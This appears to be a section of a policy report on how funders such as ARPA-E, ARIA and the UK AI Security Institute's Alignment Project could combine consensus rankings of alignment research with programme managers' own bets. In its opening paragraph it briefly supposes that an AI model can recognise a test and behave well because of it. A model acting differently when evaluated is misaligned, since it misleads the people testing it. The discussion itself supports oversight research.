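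Fusion reactions release neutrons, but a stray beam of fast particles can also produce them without the whole plasma being hot. ARPA-E therefore refused to accept a neutron count alone as proof that a team had reached a milestone. It also spent about $8 million on eight teams that built portable instruments to check other people's experiments. Two of these teams took measurements on Zap Energy's machine, which gave investors more reason to believe the company's results. A model's good behaviour in a test can also mislead, so an alignment programme would probably need independent testers too. Their job would be harder, because a model, unlike a plasma, can recognise a test and behave well because of it.

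The chip makers that planned SEMATECH's research also paid about half its costs and expected to use the results in their own factories. That made their priorities more credible than survey answers, since they lost money if they chose badly. It also helped that they could share better manufacturing methods and still compete on chip design.

AI companies are the obvious buyers of alignment research, and they have more than enough money to match a public grant. A consortium like SEMATECH might suit monitoring AI agents, since no company gains much if a rival's agent causes a disaster. But a plan backed by companies' money would probably favour tools that help them sell AI, so a public funder would still have to look for what the plan left out. Fusion shows that a field can manage without buyers for a while if investors expect some eventually. It is less clear who would invest in ways to supervise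 systems that don't exist yet.

Fusion researchers who disagreed about designs still had a reason to support a common plan, because they could share the equipment it proposed. Their community plan called for immediate work on a new neutron source for testing materials and on the design of a new American tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine. Few universities or start-ups could build either alone. ALPHA's teams also borrowed older machines at universities, which kept their projects cheap.

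The closest equivalent in alignment research is access to the most capable AI models and the computing power to study them. Companies own most of both and can decide who uses them. An outside team that has tested its method only on small models may end up like GAMOW's teams, ready for a realistic trial but with nowhere to run it. Researchers might do more good by using a shared plan to argue for that access than by using it to tell a programme manager which problem to choose.

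## Ways to combine a consensus ranking with programme managers' bets

A funder can use a consensus ranking without promising to follow it, and there are at least five ways to do so while programme managers still make their own bets. These differ mainly in how much of the manager's job they replace, which matters a lot if the parts of the ARPA model work only together.

### Does the ARPA model come as a bundle?

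Azoulay and colleagues borrowed the idea of a bundle from research on companies. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described business practices that each raise the return to adopting the others, so a firm that copies only some may gain little. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model may be such a bundle, because every part of it relies on talented staff with real authority.

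The earlier example of ten long shots shows how this could happen. Being able to stop failing projects raised the average best result of the risky projects from 5.2 to about 6.2. It would make no difference to ten safe projects, because they never fail, and their best result would stay at 1. Choosing risky projects over safe ones therefore raises the average best result by 5.2 for a funder that can stop failures, but by only 4.2 for one that can't.

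DARPA's history suggests that the parts of the ARPA model may depend on each other less than Azoulay and colleagues suspect. The agency relied mostly on betting on the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, and emphasised go/no-go reviews under Heilmeier and Tether. It started the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in one of the looser periods. Active management never disappeared, though, because researchers had to report every quarter throughout these periods.

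An outside ranking is most directly relevant to the choice of problem. The table gives a rough judgment of how much discretion each arrangement would take from the manager.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the problem | Who picks and stops projects | Threat to the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional funders follow the ranking, the ARPA-style funder looks elsewhere | Manager | Manager | Low |
| Managers read an unordered list | Manager | Manager | Low |
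| Leaders hire for a ranked area | Manager, within a field that leaders favour | Manager | Low, if leaders keep their word |
| Partners fix the area of a joint programme | Partners, then manager | Manager, if the partners agree | High |
| Programme results feed the next ranking | Manager | Manager | Low, unless the results affect budgets |

### Following the ranking and looking for what it missed

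Conventional funders, such as research councils, could invite proposals in the highest-ranked areas and choose among them by peer review. Programme managers at an ARPA-style funder would instead use the same ranking to look for areas that experts disagree about, areas that too few people rated, and problems that need a larger budget than the survey assumed.

This division of labour fits Azoulay and colleagues' view that ARPA agencies complement other funders rather than replace them. They sort funders by who generates the ideas and who controls the work. ARPA staff set the mission and manage the projects closely. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both to researchers. Venture capitalists wait for other people's ideas but get deeply involved in carrying them out, while the Gates Foundation picks a mission and lets researchers explore it freely. A ranking is probably most useful to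 a funder like the Gates Foundation, which has to choose areas but doesn't need a detailed plan for each project.

ARPA-E already uses the official fusion roadmap to decide what to avoid, and its programme directors keep their usual authority. This approach can still fail, because a manager whose job is to disagree with a ranking may forget that most ideas experts rate poorly are probably poor. Conventional funders may also be unable to pay for everything left to them, as with the fusion roadmap.

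#### How much money to move

Suppose a government has £100 million for alignment research and would get 10 units of value by spending it all in ranked areas. Moving £30 million to an ARPA-style funder reduces the value from those areas to 8.5, not 7, because the conventional funders drop their weakest projects first. If the experts behind the ranking missed something important, the £30 million produces 10 units. Otherwise it produces nothing. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance that the experts missed something, moving the money pays when

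10p > 1.5, or p > 0.15

A 15% chance is a low threshold in a field whose experts disagree as much as the IAPS respondents did about verifiable AI. But it applies only if the ARPA-style funder is certain to find whatever the experts missed. If the funder would find and solve the problem only one time in five, the expected gain falls to 2 units and the break-even chance rises to 75%. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the move is never worthwhile.

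The result also depends on the conventional funders having weak projects to drop. If they lost value in proportion to their budget, moving £30 million would reduce value by 3 units and the break-even chance would double to 30%. Moving a second £30 million would lose more value than the first, since better projects would have to go. If it reduced the value produced in ranked areas from 8.5 to 6 units and added at most 2 units elsewhere, it would be a mistake even if it were certain that the experts had missed something.

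### An unordered list of problems

A funder can also use the consensus list without its ranking. The published list would include a short account of why each problem matters, where experts disagree, who already funds it and how a team could show progress. Programme managers would read the list when they start looking for a problem, but wouldn't have to justify choosing one that isn't on it.

Dropping the order loses little information, because scores like those in the IAPS survey can't reliably separate areas ranked next to each other. It also means a manager doesn't have to explain why the agency is spending tens of millions on an area ranked 54th. The bundle is safe because managers keep all their authority.

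The drawback is that programme managers may ignore the list without anyone knowing. An agency could ask each manager to note, before pitching a programme, which listed problems they considered and why they rejected them. This would take an afternoon and would give the people who compile such lists some evidence of whether the lists influence managers' choices.

Readers can also infer a ranking from a list that wasn't meant to have one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Our priority research areas*, a list of subjects for its alignment research fund, the Alignment Project. Staff arranged the subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. They warned readers not to treat a longer entry as a sign of importance, since the level of detail mostly reflected what they and their collaborators had worked on. Applicants might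 still reasonably have guessed that a long entry meant the institute was keen on that subject.

### Hiring for a ranked area

As in the earlier example of monitoring AI agents, an agency's leaders can recruit a programme manager from a research area in the consensus ranking and accept that this person might propose something else. The manager still designs the programme, selects the projects and actively manages them.

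However, this approach is slow. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the agency's second group of programme directors joined in April 2025. One of them, Alex Obadia, leads Scaling Trust, which invited proposals ten months later. A director who starts in May 2027 and works at the same pace would invite proposals in about March 2028. If ARIA's leaders had chosen the field using a mid-2026 ranking, that ranking would be almost two years old by then.

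Relying on one person to cover an area also means that work can stop when that person is away. ARIA has an opportunity space on helping societies make decisions about complex problems, and work on the space's first programme stopped while the programme director was on extended leave.

The arrangement threatens the bundle only if leaders break the deal. If a director hired to work on monitoring becomes convinced that another problem matters more, leaders must let the director switch to it. Otherwise they have assigned a problem after all, and future candidates will probably hear about it.

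### A joint programme with a fixed area

Several funders can agree on an area and a budget, then let one programme manager choose and run the projects. A ranking could help them agree, since none of them would have to accept another's favourite subject. GAMOW, ARPA-E's fusion programme, partly worked this way, as ARPA-E ran it and another office paid about half its costs. A joint programme can afford larger projects, and a partner that helped pay for the research may be more willing to use it.

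Partners who pay usually want a say in decisions, however, and in JUMP 2.0 a council chose the research centres. Azoulay and colleagues' warning matters most here. If several organisations must agree before a project can end, the manager can't stop a failing project quickly and has good reason to avoid risky ones. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award after one conversation and a phone call, but a partner that had provided half the money would presumably have expected to be consulted first.

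The partners could prevent much of this by naming, in writing and at the start, one person who can end a project. They could also make the area broad enough for the manager to do some design work. For example, "oversight of AI agents" allows many more possible programmes than "a benchmark for detecting deception in agents".

### Using programme results in the next ranking

When a programme ends, the agency could publish what each team tried, what it cost, and which milestones the team missed and why. Experts would read these accounts before they next rated the area. They would then have some evidence about tractability, which the IAPS respondents mostly had to guess.

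Managers remain free to choose their programmes, at least until someone uses the new ranking to set their agency's budget. They would then have a reason to choose programmes that will look successful.

One failed project is weak evidence that a whole area is intractable. Suppose experts think an area has a 50% chance of being tractable, and that each project in a tractable area has a 30% chance of success. One failed project should lower their estimate to about 41%, while ten independent failures should lower it to about 3%. But if all ten projects relied on the same mistaken assumption, the ten failures might be little more informative than one. A useful account of a programme therefore has to include the assumptions each team made.

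Agency staff would probably have to write that account, because programme managers leave after a few years and, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, a programme's success or failure doesn't necessarily affect their next job. ARIA has begun to evaluate its programmes every year to guide future investment, and could publish a version of these evaluations. It has also funded 12 nine-month projects to test whether AI systems can plan and run scientific experiments, and designed the funding to expose failures as well as breakthroughs. Short trials like these could produce results in time for the next ranking, which a three-year programme often could not.

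### How Britain's Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project is a useful check on the idea of dividing work between conventional and ARPA-style funders, because it is a conventional research fund with an ARPA-style partner. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities that included ARIA. The total reached £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

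The institute's staff set The Alignment Project's agenda without following a consensus. They wrote in its introduction that they had "deliberately focused" on areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. Many of their alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, which ranked between 32nd and 69th in the IAPS survey. They also pointed applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and welcomed proposals on subjects their own agenda didn't cover.

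Committees had more influence over the awards. Applicants first sent a short outline. The AI Security Institute's research sponsors judged its quality, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). An outline had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. The sponsors then helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, an independent panel reviewed them, and a selection board made the final decisions. Under the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

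The institute kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". An ARPA-style agency takes almost the opposite view and counts on its managers to be advocates. They introduce researchers to one another, help to shape teams and then decide which ones to fund. Requiring a pass on every criterion may also work against unusual ideas, since an extremely original proposal can still fail on feasibility.

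Even so, the independent panel and the board decided less than the procedure suggests. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, which the institute had planned to complete in about a week. The panel and the board then rejected only 41. Specialists seem to have done much of the selection through quick judgments, which is closer to a programme manager's discretion than one would expect from a fund with two committees.

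The institute highlighted three of the 60 projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them, with a checker trained to have as little agency as possible. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make training outcomes more predictable, which is close to the area that came last in the IAPS survey. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. The institute had promised to take conflicts of interest into account, and its published procedure gave the board no part in choosing projects.

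ARIA's part in the fund is less clear. It signed a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025, but the government's February announcement gives a figure for OpenAI's contribution and none for ARIA's. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Nora Ammann, then a technical specialist at ARIA, hoped the partnership would develop "mathematically rigorous" assurances for advanced AI to complement Safeguarded AI. It is unclear whether ARIA scored applications with that in mind. Its programme directors have continued to design and run their programmes separately, so joining the coalition has not reduced their authority.

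The two bodies don't divide the work as the first arrangement requires, because both look for neglected subjects and neither has taken on funding what most experts recommend. Their budgets are also unequal. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared its budget with the £59 million for Safeguarded AI. Even after the fund grew to £27 million, Safeguarded AI made up about two-thirds of the combined total. This overstates the share going to programme managers' bets on alignment, because much of ARIA's programme has since moved to cybersecurity. Still, the split suggests that Britain's problem may be too little conventional funding rather than too little money for bets.

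That funding is also unreliable. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer. By August, its web page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. An ARIA programme director who had left a subject to the Alignment Project would have had to reconsider that decision.

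### How often to revise the ranking

Astronomers can use the same survey for ten years because the important questions and the telescopes change slowly. If 3% of a list's sound entries become misleading each year, about 74% will still be sound after ten years (0.97^10). At 30% a year, 49% will be sound after two years and 3% after ten. Nobody has measured the rate for either field, but alignment research is probably much closer to 30%.

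Funders' behaviour supports this. The AI Security Institute calls its wider research agenda a "snapshot in time" and has changed it as AI's abilities and risks have shifted. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, wrote in its annual report that the agency had made "bold revisions" to its AI programmes to keep up. When ARIA (2026) invited proposals on verified software, it cited evidence of AI's growing role in hacking and security research. That evidence appeared between November 2025 and April 2026, after respondents had completed the IAPS survey.

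A two-year process like the decadal survey would therefore be too slow. At the faster rate, half the list would be out of date by the time it was published. The IAPS survey was much faster, taking about two months from the last response to publication, but it involved far less discussion.

Some parts of a ranking also go out of date faster than others. In three years, people will probably still need to know how to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But whether $10 million would help, and whether companies are already doing the work, could change within months. It would make sense to rebuild the list of problems every two years or so and update the judgments on tractability and other funding every six to twelve months, with extra updates when something important changes.

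Only about a tenth of the people IAPS invited took part in its survey, and repeating it every six months might reduce participation further. With so few raters, an area could also rise or fall in the ranking because different people answered, and a funder that reacted would be responding to noise. Asking the same panel each time, and reporting how many members had changed their minds, would help distinguish real shifts in opinion from changes in who responded.

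Programme managers shouldn't switch problems with every update to the ranking. There might be four or five updates during a three-year programme, and its teams need time to produce anything. A manager could instead use each update to check the few assumptions the programme depends on, such as the assumption that industry hasn't started to solve the same problem.

### Could an ARPA-style funder commission a ranking?

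ARIA could itself pay for a ranking of alignment research. The law lets it fund social science, and it already pays outside organisations to build networks of researchers and start companies in its fields. Even a £500,000 survey would cost only about 0.4% of the £128.5 million ARIA spent on research and development in the year to March 2026.

If ARIA paid for the survey, it could ask questions that existing rankings leave out. Its managers might want to know what £30 million would achieve over three years, who else is likely to do the work, which areas rest on the same assumption, and what result would change a sceptic's mind. They could also ask experts which problem they would work on if no committee had to approve it.

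Many of the best-qualified respondents would hope to apply for ARIA's money, so they might rate their own subjects generously, or guess what ARIA wanted and recommend that. ARIA could then cite the ranking as independent support for a programme it had already chosen. The Singapore Consensus, to which David Dalrymple contributed, raised a similar doubt.

A separate organisation would therefore need to choose the respondents and publish every rating along with the rater's interests. ARIA could suggest questions but shouldn't see the results before they are published. ARIA should also say that it isn't promising to follow the results, or researchers will treat the survey as an early round of applications.

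The AI Security Institute would be an obvious partner, since it needs to decide which subjects to offer grants in and already has an agreement with ARIA. The two could share the cost of the survey, though the institute would have more use for the areas where experts agree, and ARIA's programme directors for the disagreements and gaps.
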